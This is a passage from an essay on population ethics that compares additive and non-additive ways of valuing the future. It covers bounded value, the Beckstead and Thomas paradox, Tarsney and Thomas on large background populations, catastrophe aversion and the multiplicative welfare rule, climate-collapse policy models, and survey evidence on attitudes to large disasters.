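On a linear view, value grows in proportion to resources, so a tiny chance of an enormous future can be worth more than a certainty of a very good one. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion happy, free people in our solar system. On the linear view, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is worth far more than a guarantee of this utopia. One way to avoid this result is to treat value as bounded, so that added good counts for less as the total approaches a ceiling.

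A ceiling on value can make a local disaster more or less important, depending on whether it applies to goods and bads together or separately. Suppose x units of good are worth f(x) = 1 − 2^(−x), so that each extra unit halves the remaining distance to a ceiling of 1. An evaluator could bound goods and bads together, using f(goods − bads) when the goods are larger, or separately, using f(goods) − f(bads). The table shows how much a disaster reduces the value of a history that would otherwise contain only good.

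| Disaster | History with 10 units of good | History with 2 units of good |
|---|---|---|
| Removes 1 unit of good, either method | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Adds 1 unit of bad, bounded together | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Adds 1 unit of bad, bounded apart | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If we bound goods and bads together, a disaster barely reduces the value of a splendid history. If we bound them separately, one unit of bad removes half the value of a nearly perfect history, and no amount of extra good can make up for it. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a civilisation that spreads across all 10²² stars it could reach. They assume that the common-sense utopia achieves at least half of the maximum value, and that goods and bads have equal bounds and count separately. On these assumptions, the civilisation loses more than half of the achievable value even if only one part in 10²² of it is bad.

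They think it more natural to bound goods and bads separately, but they find any meaningful lower bound implausible. In the example, a second unit of bad lowers the value by only 0.25 and a third by only 0.125, so past horrors would make new ones less important. Leaving bads unbounded avoids this problem, but then enough suffering outweighs any amount of good, much as on a lexical view. Bounding goods and bads together is also strange, because if huge amounts of each cancel out exactly, adding one small utopia raises the value from zero to most of the way to the upper bound.

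The two methods also differ in how far they depart from additivity. Bounding goods and bads together changes only choices between gambles, as taking the square root of the total did, while bounding them separately also changes choices that involve no risk. For example, when they are bounded separately, a project that adds 3 units of good and 1 of bad is an improvement of about 0.38 if nothing has happened yet, but makes things worse by about 0.50 if the past already contains 10 units of good. A civilisation with a very good past would therefore have to reject a project that a new civilisation should accept.

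### Remote galaxies and false histories

A defender of the sum could leave value unbounded and add a separate rule against extreme gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a linear view of value allows this. But *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that any such caution has unwelcome consequences.

Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers ten times as many years at a 0.1 per cent lower chance, and repeats the offer 50,000 times. Each trade looks good, but someone who accepts them all has less than one chance in a billion trillion of living any longer. They prove that if betterness is transitive, a theory must be either reckless or timid. A reckless theory implies that it is better to give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough payoff. A timid theory implies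 that it is sometimes better to turn down an arbitrarily large increase in a payoff to avoid a slight drop in its probability. For someone who maximises expected value, being timid amounts to having an upper limit on how much value an outcome can have.

Every timid theory makes some choices depend on remote events that the chooser can't affect. We can illustrate this with the function f and a distant galaxy that has an even chance of containing 20 units of good. The table shows what two projects would add here in each of three possible cases.

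| | Chance 0.5 | Chance 0.001 | Chance 0.499 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good in the distant galaxy | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Small project adds | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Large project adds | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

The large project offers 50,000 times as much good with 500 times the probability. But it succeeds only when the distant galaxy is flourishing and the total is already near the ceiling, so it raises expected value by about 0.0000005. The small project raises it by about 0.001, so the evaluator prefers it. Without the distant galaxy, the large project would be far better. This is the Egyptology objection with much higher stakes. Beckstead and Thomas allow that modest violations of separability might be acceptable, but find violations this large deeply troubling.

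The dependence can also be on humanity's own past. In another of their cases, the historians of a utopia have good evidence that life was always excellent, but can't quite rule out that an earlier generation faked the records to hide a terrible past. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are true, and another would benefit a few people only if the records are false. Suppose the past contained 20 units of good if the records are true and none if they are false, and the chance that they are false is one in a thousand. If the first policy would add 1 unit and the second 0.01, the second still has the higher expected value, by a factor of about 14. An additive evaluator would choose the first.

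The ceiling could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes, so that distant galaxies no longer matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such a view can prefer one prospect to another even when the other gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value. The utopia's historians also still have the same influence on policy, unless the evaluator leaves out humanity's past too. An additive evaluator avoids all these results, but it must either accept recklessness or add a rule for gambles that brings the dependence back. Redescribing periods doesn't help, because a description that included the distance to the ceiling would have to include the total for all the other periods.

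### Copies and variety

A ceiling on value can also apply to each kind of thing separately, so that a duplicate adds less than something new. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that if diversity matters, a future of nearly identical lives could lose almost all its value, even if each life were as good as possible.

Suppose a musical tradition is worth 10 where it first appears and an exact duplicate elsewhere adds 5. If two regions share the tradition, a disaster that ends it in one of them reduces the total value by 5. Losing the surviving copy would then reduce it by a further 10. In this example, a local catastrophe does less damage than it would if no other region had the tradition, and it makes the remaining places more important to protect.

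Some of the value of variety is compatible with a sum over periods and places. Varied crops are less likely to fail together, and people enjoy hearing music they haven't heard before. The evaluator can count these benefits when and where they occur. The view that variety matters in itself is more plausible for music or species than for people. If two planets that never make contact contain identical lives, a disaster on the second hurts its inhabitants just as much as if the first had never existed. It is hard to believe that their deaths matter only half as much because the same lives exist elsewhere.

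An additive evaluator could count every person's welfare in full and add a separate value for each kind of music, species or way of life that ever exists. Adding these values is a substantive assumption, because it implies that losing one kind leaves the value of the others unchanged. But the total is now a sum over people and kinds, not over periods. We could try to turn it back into a sum over periods by crediting each kind to the period in which it first appears. The value of composing a song today would then depend on whether anyone had composed it before, even in a civilisation whose music is completely lost.

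## Does it matter in a very large world whether value is additive?

On non-additive views, the welfare of remote people like the ancient Egyptians can affect what we should do now, which seems wrong. But if there are enough remote people, many non-additive views rank our options almost exactly as an additive view would. Tarsney and Thomas prove this in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (*Ergo*, 2024). Carl Shulman had sketched the argument, without the proofs, in *Population ethics and inaccessible populations* (2014).

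Without a background population, the two kinds of view can disagree sharply. If only ten billion people exist, all at a welfare of 1, then under total utilitarianism it is better to add a large enough number of people at 1.5 than to raise the ten billion to 2. Under average utilitarianism it is worse, however many people are added.

Now consider a world with a background population of 1,000,000 people at 5, whom our choice doesn't affect. Adding 100 people at 8 raises the average by 300/1,000,100, or about 0.00030. Adding 200 raises it by 600/1,000,200, or about 0.00060. In general, adding n people at welfare w to N people at an average of c raises the average by

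n(w − c)/(n + N).

If n is much smaller than N, the denominator hardly changes, so each new person counts for their welfare minus 5, as on a critical-level view with c = 5.

Suppose the 200 people live in two centuries, 100 in each. The second century's people raise the average by 0.00029991 if the first century's people exist, and by 0.00029997 if a disaster prevents the first century's people from being born, a difference of only 0.02 per cent. If the background contained just 100 people at 5, the second century's people would raise the average by 0.5 with the first century's people and by 1.5 without them.

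### When the two views agree

Tarsney and Thomas say that a view converges with an additive view if, for any two groups X and Y that we might add to the world, it prefers adding X whenever the additive view does, provided the background population is large enough. If the additive view ranks X and Y equally, the other view may rank them either way. They also prove that the two views come to agree on the relative sizes of differences in value, which matters for gambles.

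Average utilitarianism converges with a critical-level view whose c is the average welfare of the background, and here they can say how large the background must be. Let n(X) be the number of people in X and V(X) their total welfare minus c per person. If V(X) is greater than V(Y), the average view also prefers X whenever

N > [n(X)V(Y) − n(Y)V(X)] / [V(X) − V(Y)].

For example, suppose the background population has an average welfare of 5, X is 200 people at 8, and Y is 100 people at 10. Then V(X) is 600, V(Y) is 500, and the threshold is a background of 400 people. With 300 people in the background, adding X gives an average of 6.2 and adding Y gives 6.25, so the average view prefers Y. With 1,000, adding X gives 5.5 and adding Y gives about 5.45, so it prefers X.

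Variable-value views converge with the same critical-level view, but no single population threshold applies to all of them, because for any population size, some of these views stay close to total utilitarianism up to that size.

The proofs rely on something like the fact that a short stretch of a smooth curve looks straight. Tarsney and Thomas work out how fast the value of a huge population changes as we add a few people, and this rate is a sum over the people added. These views are therefore roughly additive in a limited sense, because the lives we can affect contribute almost independently of one another as long as they are few compared with the background. How much each life contributes still depends on the background. For an average utilitarian, if the million people were at 9 instead of 5, adding people at 8 would make things worse. An average utilitarian therefore still needs to know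 how well off past people were, including the ancient Egyptians, to find the critical level.

### Inequality and rank

Egalitarian views that subtract a penalty for inequality from total or average welfare converge with an additive view as the background population grows, provided that the proportion of people at every welfare level, not just the average, stays the same. The measure of inequality must also depend only on these proportions and vary smoothly with them. The additive view is prioritarian if the egalitarian view always counts it as better to make someone better off, and never counts it as worse to transfer welfare to someone who remains worse off than the giver.

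Suppose the penalty per person is a quarter of the average welfare gap between two members of the population, and half the background population has welfare 0 and half has welfare 10. An extra unit of welfare then counts for 1.5 if it goes to someone below 0, because it narrows the gap between that person and everyone in the background. It counts for 1 if it goes to someone between 0 and 10, and for 0.5 if it goes to someone above 10.

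Other egalitarian views weight each person by rank, starting with the worst off. If the weights fall towards a positive number, the view converges with total utilitarianism, at least when nobody we add is worse off than everyone in the background. If each weight is a fixed fraction of the one before, the view doesn't converge with any reasonable additive view. Suppose that fraction is 0.9 and the background is 100 people at welfare level 100. Adding two people at 99 is then better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000, because the person at 1,000 ranks last and has almost no weight. With a large background, such a view becomes separable and gives the worse off absolute priority, but Tarsney and Thomas find some of its implications crazy.

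The theorems also don't cover some other non-additive rules. A rule that multiplies values doesn't necessarily converge with one that adds them, and a lexical priority on preventing extreme suffering remains absolute however large the background is.

### How large is the background?

Fewer than ten billion people are alive today, and roughly 10¹¹ have ever lived. Animals make the background population far larger. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals are alive at any time and that at least a tenth of them die each year. This gives at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰.

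Whether these numbers are large enough depends on how many lives are still to come. If ten billion people at a time live for a century each over the next billion years, there will be about 10¹⁷ more people, which is comparable to the number of past mammals. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that a civilisation spread through space could support 10⁵² lives as digital minds. Only life elsewhere could provide a larger background. The universe is at least 100 times larger than the part we could ever reach, so if life arises in many places, at least 99 per cent of all life is probably beyond our influence.

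Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident in this argument than in their figures for past animals. Mogensen gives a reason for caution in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. The observable universe may contain 10²⁰ Earth-like planets, about 80 per cent of them older than Earth, yet we have found no evidence of life on any of them. Earth may therefore be unusual, perhaps because it has a species that accumulates technology.

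Many people would count a mouse for less than a human. If every past mammal counts for a fiftieth of a person, the background falls to about 10¹⁶. If animals count in proportion to their lifespans and the number of neurons in their cortex, it falls to about 10¹³, still a thousand times the number of people alive today. If only humans count, the background is about 10¹¹, which may be large enough for ordinary policy but is tiny compared with the number of future people whose existence extinction could prevent.

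An average utilitarian could also ignore everyone beyond our influence, including the dead, and average only over the future. But then people at different dates can work against each other. Suppose A first creates either one person at welfare 0 who lives now or one person at −1 who lives later. B then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6, who also live later. If A creates the person at 0, B ignores that life because it is already over, and creates one person at 6. A's average is then 3. If A creates the person at −1, B creates the three people at 5 to raise the average, and A's average is 3.5. A therefore creates the person at −1. Yet both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three people at 5, which averages 3.75 for A and 5 for B.

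### How bad is extinction?

Tarsney and Thomas ask how much welfare the present generation should give up to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would drastically shrink the future population. They assume 10¹⁰ present people at welfare level 1, 10¹⁷ future people at level 2 if the catastrophe doesn't happen, a background population at level 0, and a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe. From their results we can calculate the share of present welfare worth giving up to lower that risk by one in a billion.

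| View | Background population | Share of present welfare worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 0.0000002% |
| Average | 10¹³ | 0.0004% |
| Average | 10²⁰ | 2% |
| Critical-level, c = 0 | Any | 2% |

On the average view, the number of future people has almost no effect on the sacrifice worth making when there is no background population. With a background of 10¹³, that sacrifice is about 2,000 times larger than with none, because the background dilutes the effect of a loss to the present generation, while the 10¹⁷ future people raise the average almost to 2. Making the future population even larger would add very little. The sacrifice grows in proportion to the number of future people only when the background is much larger than the future population, as in the third row.

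So the claim that extinction would be extraordinarily bad doesn't require additivity. An average utilitarian can accept it if the background population greatly outnumbers the present generation, which it does if past animals count. The stronger claim that extinction is worse in proportion to the number of lives it prevents requires a background population larger than the whole future population. For a future of 10⁵² lives, the background would have to include aliens to be that large.

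An earlier version of Tarsney and Thomas's paper also considers a choice between certain extinction and certain survival. Here the average view can require huge sacrifices even without a background population. Suppose survival would add 10¹⁷ future people at welfare level 2. If present people would be at 1.5 with extinction, the average view implies that survival is better even if it lowers each of them to almost −5 million, because they would be such a small part of the total population. But if present people would be at 1 with survival, the view implies that extinction is better if it raises each of them by slightly more than 1.

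### When the background is miserable, or better off than we are

These figures assume that future people would be better off than the background. If they would be worse off, their existence is bad on the average view, and when the background is large, how bad it is grows in proportion to their number.

The average could also be below zero. Mogensen points out that wild animals make up most of Earth's past population, and that their lives may contain more suffering than happiness. The average view would then behave like a critical-level view with a negative c, and it could favour human survival even if most future lives were not worth living. Most philosophers find this implication extremely implausible. However, Mogensen and his colleagues found that people tended to approve of adding miserable lives that raised the average when they compared concrete populations, but tended to disapprove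 when asked about it in the abstract.

Convergence also weakens one of the main reasons for accepting the average view, that it avoids the repugnant conclusion. If a million background people are at welfare level 0, adding 2,000 people at 1 raises the average more than adding ten people at 100. If the million are at 5, the average view also implies something like the sadistic conclusion. An additive view implies only one of these two conclusions, depending on its critical level.

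Other people could exploit this. Tarsney and Thomas imagine total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy who create vast numbers of small animals with bland lives and send us the evidence. Average utilitarians here would then act like total utilitarians. Tarsney and Thomas don't think this is a serious objection, since nearly everyone can be exploited in some way.

### Not knowing how many others there are

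Tarsney and Thomas assume that an average utilitarian facing risk should maximise expected average welfare. This gives small worlds a lot of influence, because one person's welfare changes the average more when there are fewer others. Shulman concluded that, on a standard decision theory, average utilitarians who are unsure whether distant civilisations exist should act as if none do. Past animals therefore support the argument better than aliens do, because we know the animals existed.

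In *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, Tarsney takes this problem to an extreme. Suppose you think there is a one-in-a-billion chance that you are the only person who exists, and that otherwise there are 10¹⁷ others. Giving yourself one unit of welfare raises the expected average by at least 10⁻⁹, while giving one unit each to a million others raises it by about 10⁻¹¹. To maximize expected average welfare, you should therefore help yourself, even though you are almost certain that the others exist.

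One reply, *Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney*, relies on the self-indication assumption, under which your own existence is evidence that many people exist. The assumption makes the one-person world much less likely, but it also supports the hypothesis that the population is infinite.

Gustafsson and Spears, in *Ex Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected* (2023), object to the same rule without assuming that any life is bad. They show that it can favour an option that is worse for everyone affected. Suppose that Bob is the only person who ever lives if a coin lands heads, and that 99 others also exist if it lands tails. One option gives Bob 4 on heads and 1 on tails, the other gives him 1 on heads and 10 on tails, and neither affects anyone else. The second option is clearly better for Bob, but the first has a higher expected average because his gain of 9 on tails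 is averaged over a hundred people.

A large background also makes every choice less important in absolute terms, because each option changes the average less, even though convergence preserves how the options compare. Shulman notes that people who also value things such as virtue or friendship might decide to attend to those when they can hardly affect the average.

### Infinite worlds

If the background is infinite, adding or harming a finite number of people doesn't change the average. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that average utilitarians should then compare options by the critical-level sum for the people affected, with the critical level c set at the background's average. Average utilitarianism would then agree exactly with an additive view.

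But an infinite population may not have a single average. If infinitely many people are at 0 and infinitely many at 10, the average is 5 if we count them in equal numbers, and 9 if we count nine people at 10 for every one at 0. We could instead average over larger and larger regions of space and time, but the average may never converge, or it may depend on where we start. *Population ethics in an infinite universe*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues for judging infinite worlds by averages over space and time. But without the critical-level sum, such an average would make every local catastrophe irrelevant, because a disaster that affects only finitely many people doesn't change it.

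## Should a disaster that strikes everyone at once count for more?

The earlier choice between an all-or-nothing coin flip and a mixed one also arises for generations. Suppose two generations each have an even chance of perishing in a disaster, and the second can exist even if the first perishes, and vice versa. A generation that survives is worth 1, and one that perishes is worth 0. In one lottery, a coin flip decides whether both survive or both perish. In the other, exactly one perishes, and the coin decides which. Someone who adds up expected welfare is again indifferent, but others may prefer the second lottery because it guarantees that one generation survives.

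People who are catastrophe averse would rather losses didn't all occur together, even when the expected number is the same. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) illustrates this with the US president and vice president, who don't fly together. Suppose each flight has a 1 per cent chance of crashing. If the two share a plane, there is a 1 per cent chance that both die. If they fly separately, that chance falls to 0.01 per cent, but the chance that at least one of them dies rises to 1.99 per cent. Someone who is catastrophe averse accepts more frequent disasters so that each is smaller.

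The economist Thomas Schelling gave the opposite advice, that a family should fly together. Suppose four relatives must fly and one of the four planes is defective, but nobody knows which. If they take separate planes, one of them is certain to die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, each still has a one-in-four chance of dying, but there is almost no chance that any of them will be left to grieve.

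An additive evaluator can agree with both pieces of advice because it counts lasting effects as they happen. Losing both leaders could disrupt a country for years, and a bereaved family also suffers for years. The harder question is whether it matters that losses occur together if this has no further effects.

### Sharing risk equally

Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that catastrophe aversion can conflict with sharing risk equally. Suppose two people face independent risks of death of 5 and 15 per cent. The chance that both die is 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.75 per cent. If we equalise the risks at 10 per cent each, the expected number of deaths stays at 0.2, but the chance that both die rises to 1 per cent. The chance that both survive rises by the same 0.25 percentage points. If two independent risks add up to a fixed total, the chance that both people die is highest when the risks are equal.

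Keeney's result assumes that the risks are independent. In the second lottery at the start of this section, the two generations have an equal chance of surviving, but a single coin flip decides which one does, so they can't both die. Real policies seldom link risks in this way.

Counting a shared disaster for more also conflicts with favouring equal outcomes, because if both generations survive or both perish, neither ends up better off than the other. Marc Fleurbaey has proposed a rule that favours this equality. For each outcome, the evaluator finds the level of welfare that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then takes the expected value of that level. The table compares this rule with three others, using square roots wherever a rule gives priority to the worse off. The multiplicative rule is explained below. Each rule has its own units, so only numbers in the same row can be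 compared.

| Rule | Both or neither survive | One survives, the coin decides which | The first survives for certain, the second perishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of expected welfare | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of square roots of expected welfare | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Multiplicative rule, ε = 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Fleurbaey's rule | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The second rule ranks lotteries with equal chances higher, regardless of whether losses occur together. The multiplicative rule penalises catastrophes but not unequal chances. Fleurbaey's rule ranks the first lottery highest because it never leaves one generation worse off than the other.

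Anyone who distinguishes between the first two lotteries violates the Pareto principle, since each generation has the same chance of surviving in both. Catastrophe aversion can even favour an option that is worse for everyone. Suppose a third lottery gives each generation a 40 per cent chance of surviving, but the two never survive together, so there is an 80 per cent chance that exactly one does. The multiplicative rule gives this lottery 0.8 and the first lottery 0.75, but both generations would prefer the first because it gives each a 50 per cent chance.

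### How dread of extinction leads to discounting

Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber derived a welfare function in 2008 that treats all generations equally but allows for catastrophe aversion. Under the assumptions of the climate-collapse model described earlier, a planner can use only a discounted sum or the multiplicative form. Treating generations equally then rules out impatience, which leaves the plain sum and

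U = [1 − (1 − εu1)(1 − εu2)...(1 − εuT)]/ε,

where ut is the welfare of generation t, T is the last generation, and every factor is positive. The order of the factors makes no difference, so no generation counts for less because it comes later. A positive ε means that the planner is averse to catastrophes, a negative ε means the opposite, and as ε approaches 0 the formula approaches the plain sum.

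Although the formula treats generations equally, the planner discounts the future heavily if there is any risk of extinction. Suppose every generation that exists has a welfare of 1, and humanity has a probability μ of dying out after each one. In a history of T generations, a small extra benefit to any one of them has a weight of (1 − ε)^(T−1) per unit. With ε = 0.1, this weight is 0.9 in a history of two generations but only about 0.00003 in a history of a hundred, so extra welfare matters most in histories that end early.

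The first generation exists in all of these histories, but the eleventh exists only in the longer ones, where a benefit counts for less. If we weight each history by its probability and add the results, each generation counts for (1 − μ)(1 − ε) times as much as the one before. The table shows how much a small benefit to the eleventh generation counts compared with the same benefit to the first.

| Chance of extinction after each generation | Plain sum | Multiplicative rule, ε = 0.1 |
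|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.345 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.99999 | 0.349 |

As extinction becomes less likely, discounting almost disappears under the plain sum but not under the multiplicative rule. Early extinction becomes very improbable, but the multiplicative rule gives a benefit in a short history so much more weight than one in a long history that the short histories still dominate the comparison.

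Dread of extinction can therefore make a planner favour the present. With ε = 0.1 and a one-in-a-thousand risk, a small benefit to the first generation counts as much as one nearly three times as large to the eleventh. This attitude justifies leaving less to later generations, even if the planner wants to protect them. That makes some sense, because a planner who fears that history will end early has a reason to make its early part go well.

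### Paying to avoid a climate collapse

Bommier and colleagues compared the multiplicative rule with a discounted sum in a model economy based on DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. They first left out climate risk. They gave the discounted sum an impatience rate of 1.5 per cent a year and chose ε so that both rules produced the same long-run interest rate. The best paths for consumption and capital were then almost identical, so nobody could have told from them which objective the planner had.

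They then added a risk that atmospheric carbon would cause an irreversible collapse, leaving consumption 85 per cent below its initial level. If carbon rises to three times its pre-industrial level, the annual chance of collapse is 0.01 per cent in their low-risk case and 1 per cent in their high-risk case.

| Risk | Best policy under the discounted sum | Best policy under the multiplicative rule |
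|---|---|---|
| Low | No cleaner technology, and carbon stays close to its path without a climate policy | Cleaner technology after the first 15 periods, and carbon never reaches double its pre-industrial level |
| High | No cleaner technology in the first years, and a modest change later | About 40 per cent of output goes to cutting emissions from the start |

With a high risk of collapse, the discounted sum led to a policy close to the one the multiplicative rule produced with a low risk. Switching from the discounted sum to the multiplicative rule therefore had about the same effect as making collapse a hundred times more likely.

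This looks like strong support for the view that additive objectives neglect catastrophes, but the main reason for the gap is impatience. Write u for current welfare, u′ for the welfare from one more unit of consumption, μ for the annual risk of collapse and θ for the rate of impatience. When consumption and risk are constant, the amount of consumption worth giving up per unit of risk reduction is

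u/[u′(μ + θ)]

under the discounted sum, and

u/(u′μ)

under the multiplicative rule. With an impatience rate of 1.5 per cent and a collapse risk of 0.01 per cent a year, the second amount is 151 times the first. But if we set θ to 0, the two formulas are the same, and ε doesn't appear in either of them. Catastrophe aversion makes an early collapse worse, but it also makes the planner care less about the later generations that a collapse would prevent. In this case the two effects cancel exactly.

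The simulations fit this explanation. When Bommier and colleagues lowered the impatience rate to 0.1 per cent and refitted both versions, the best policy under the discounted sum changed a great deal and became very similar to the best policy under the multiplicative rule, which hardly changed. Someone who wants a stricter climate policy can therefore get most of the added strictness by keeping the discounted sum and lowering the impatience rate to near zero.

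Economists who set the impatience rate to match market interest rates would object to that change. The multiplicative rule has an advantage for them because it can fit the same interest rates and still justify large sacrifices to prevent a collapse.

### What do people want?

In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the public seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare, severe ones. Some European regulators build a similar attitude into their safety limits. Under one such limit, accidents that kill at least a hundred people must be a hundred times rarer than accidents that kill at least ten. Standard cost-benefit analysis multiplies the expected number of deaths by a fixed value per life, so it gives no extra weight to deaths that occur together.

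Most survey results don't support the regulators. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies of choices about other people's lives. Thirteen point to a preference for risking a larger disaster, three point to catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed. In one of the 13, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes (1995) asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground would be worse than the same number in separate accidents. Twenty per cent thought the single accident would be worse, and 67 per cent thought the separate accidents would be. In another, Paul Slovic and colleagues (1984) asked several hundred students whether to reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70 per cent chose to reduce the accidents that kill one person, even though reducing the large accidents would have lowered the expected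 number of deaths by 10 per cent.

Some of these answers depend heavily on wording. In a problem devised by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme leads to exactly 400 deaths, and the other has a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that everyone does. When the descriptions mentioned only lives saved, 72 per cent of people chose the certain result, compared with 22 per cent when they mentioned only deaths. When James Druckman (2001) mentioned both, 43 per cent chose the certain result.

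Other answers seem to be about fairness. Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin asked 53 people how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. An equal division gave everyone a 10 per cent risk of death, while an unequal one gave half of them 5 per cent and the other half 15 per cent. All but one respondent chose the equal division. By Keeney's reasoning, the equal division makes the number of deaths more variable, but only slightly, with a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths instead of 2.96. The respondents almost certainly chose it because it treated people equally, so their answers are little evidence of whether they mind deaths occurring together.

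A study by Max Hammerton and colleagues (1982) seemed to show the opposite attitude. Of its 118 respondents, 100 thought it better to sacrifice one unnamed person than to give each of 100 people an independent one-in-a-hundred risk of death. When Keller and Sarin repeated the study, 42 of 53 people preferred the shared risk.

The type of disaster matters too. Kenshi Itaoka and colleagues (2006) found catastrophe aversion in choices about nuclear accidents, but Rheinberger (2010) found none in choices about road accidents. People dread nuclear accidents and have little control over them, and they may be reacting to this rather than to the number of deaths. Rheinberger's respondents also said a planner should be held responsible for many small accidents, but saw rare large ones as chance events.

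Many people also become less sensitive to each additional death as the number grows, which psychologists call psychophysical numbing. They may feel that an accident killing 1,000 people is less than ten times as bad as one killing 100. Like duration neglect, numbing is a poor guide to value, because the thousandth victim loses as much as the first. If it explains many of the answers, those answers give us little reason to think that deaths matter less when they occur together.

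A more recent experiment, reported in *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect* (Manghi and Di Cagno, 2025), used real money. It gave 91 participants in Rome, mostly students, €20 each and a 5 per cent chance of losing it. Participants would pay an average of €2.21 to remove the risk when each faced a separate draw, but only €1.92 when a single draw decided whether everyone lost. Manghi and Di Cagno think people find a loss easier to bear when others share it. The difference is small, and the statistics they report imply a sample of 100, not 91. Participants were also paying to protect only their own money, so we can't infer from the result how they would want a government to protect everyone.

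Nearly all these studies concern accidents or diseases that would leave most of society intact, and most involve fewer than 1,000 deaths. They are evidence against the claim that the public wants extra weight on large accidents, but we can infer much less from them about extinction, which would also prevent all later generations from existing.

### Is a plain sum enough?

An additive evaluator can reply that extinction needs no extra weight, because the sum already includes every later period that extinction would remove. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017), in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, show how much difference including those periods makes. They compared policies that would limit warming to 2°C or 3°C with a continuation of past emission trends. Their planner had no impatience, and the annual risk of extinction was 0.1 per cent plus a further amount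 for each degree of warming above 1°C.

Under total utilitarianism, the 3°C policy was better than continuing past trends even if each degree of warming added only one in ten million to the annual risk of extinction. This was true even without counting the ordinary damage that warming does to the economy. With neither that damage nor any added risk, continuing past trends was better, so the tiny risk of extinction was enough to change which policy was better.

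Méjean and colleagues had to run their calculations over 10,000 years because most of the benefit lies far in the future, and a shorter horizon could leave out enough of it to make continuing past trends look better. The result also depends on population ethics. With moderate inequality aversion, the 2°C policy was better than the 3°C policy under total utilitarianism at an added risk of one in ten million per degree, but the added risk had to be about a hundred times larger under average utilitarianism.

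*Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2023) finds that, given a very small risk of catastrophe, strict climate policies are best when aversion to inequality between generations is either low or high. Economists usually expect this aversion to justify weaker policy, because future people will probably be richer and better able to bear the damage. Stronger aversion does reduce the weight of ordinary future damage, but it also increases the weight of the catastrophe.

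We can see why from the welfare formula in their earlier paper, where η measures inequality aversion. Suppose someone today consumes 10 units, a future person would consume 20, and a life lived at 1 unit adds nothing to total welfare. If η is 0.5, giving the future person one more unit is worth about 0.7 units of consumption today, and that person's existence is worth about 22 units. If η is 5, the extra unit is worth only 0.03 units today, but the person's existence is worth about 25,000. With high inequality aversion, a small sacrifice by a well-off person today counts for very little, so it is easily worth making to ensure that another well-off person exists.

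The additive reply is weaker for disasters that humanity would survive. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die with a 50% chance that 400 die and a certainty that 200 die. The expected number of deaths is 200 in each case, but Sunstein would give priority to the first risk, because losing two-thirds of the US population would be more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. Additive values can explain much of this, because after the larger disaster there might be too few people left to run hospitals or grow food, and no unaffected region nearby to send help. An additive evaluator should count these effects as well as the deaths. Without them, the evaluator would have to treat the three risks as equally bad.

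A plain sum also permits the extreme gambles discussed earlier, which the multiplicative rule rejects. Suppose humanity can have either ten more generations for certain or an even chance of 1,000 more generations or immediate extinction. The expected totals are 10 and 500, so an additive evaluator takes the gamble. Under the multiplicative rule with ε = 0.1, the certain option scores about 6.5 and the gamble about 5. Even a prize of a million generations would not raise the gamble's score above 5, because the rule caps the value of any history at 10.

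The same ceiling gives a planner who dreads early extinction less reason than an additive planner to invest in protection that lasts for many generations. Suppose the risk of extinction after each generation is one in a thousand. Under the plain sum, halving the risk permanently is worth 2,000 times as much as halving it only for the present generation. Under the multiplicative rule with ε = 0.1, it is worth only about ten times as much.

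## Must a fair and consistent group decision remember the past?

A family, company or country often has to rank futures for members who want different things. Someone designing a rule for this might want it to satisfy the Pareto principle, be time-consistent, and depend only on the future, because nobody can change the past. In *The aggregation of preferences* (2011), Zuber proved that a rule can have all three properties only if each member's utility is additive over time and the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. For the ranking to be stationary as well, all members must discount the future at the same constant rate. Zuber thinks real people are unlikely to meet these conditions.

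The sum follows from Gorman's theorem about overlapping sets. Suppose Alice and Bob each care only about their own consumption. By the Pareto principle, if two plans differ only in what Alice gets, the group must rank them as she does, whatever Bob gets. So Alice's consumption, today and later, is separable from Bob's. If the group is also time consistent and ignores the past, its ranking of what both people consume from tomorrow on can't depend on what they consume today, so their consumption from tomorrow on is separable too.

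The two sets overlap in Alice's future, and neither contains the other. Gorman's theorem then implies that Alice's present, Alice's future and Bob's future each contribute a separate term to a sum. Applying the same argument to Bob adds a term for his present, and repeating it from each later day splits the future into single days. The group's utility is therefore a sum with one term for each person on each day. Alice's own utility must be the sum of her terms, because the group ranks plans as she does when only her consumption changes.

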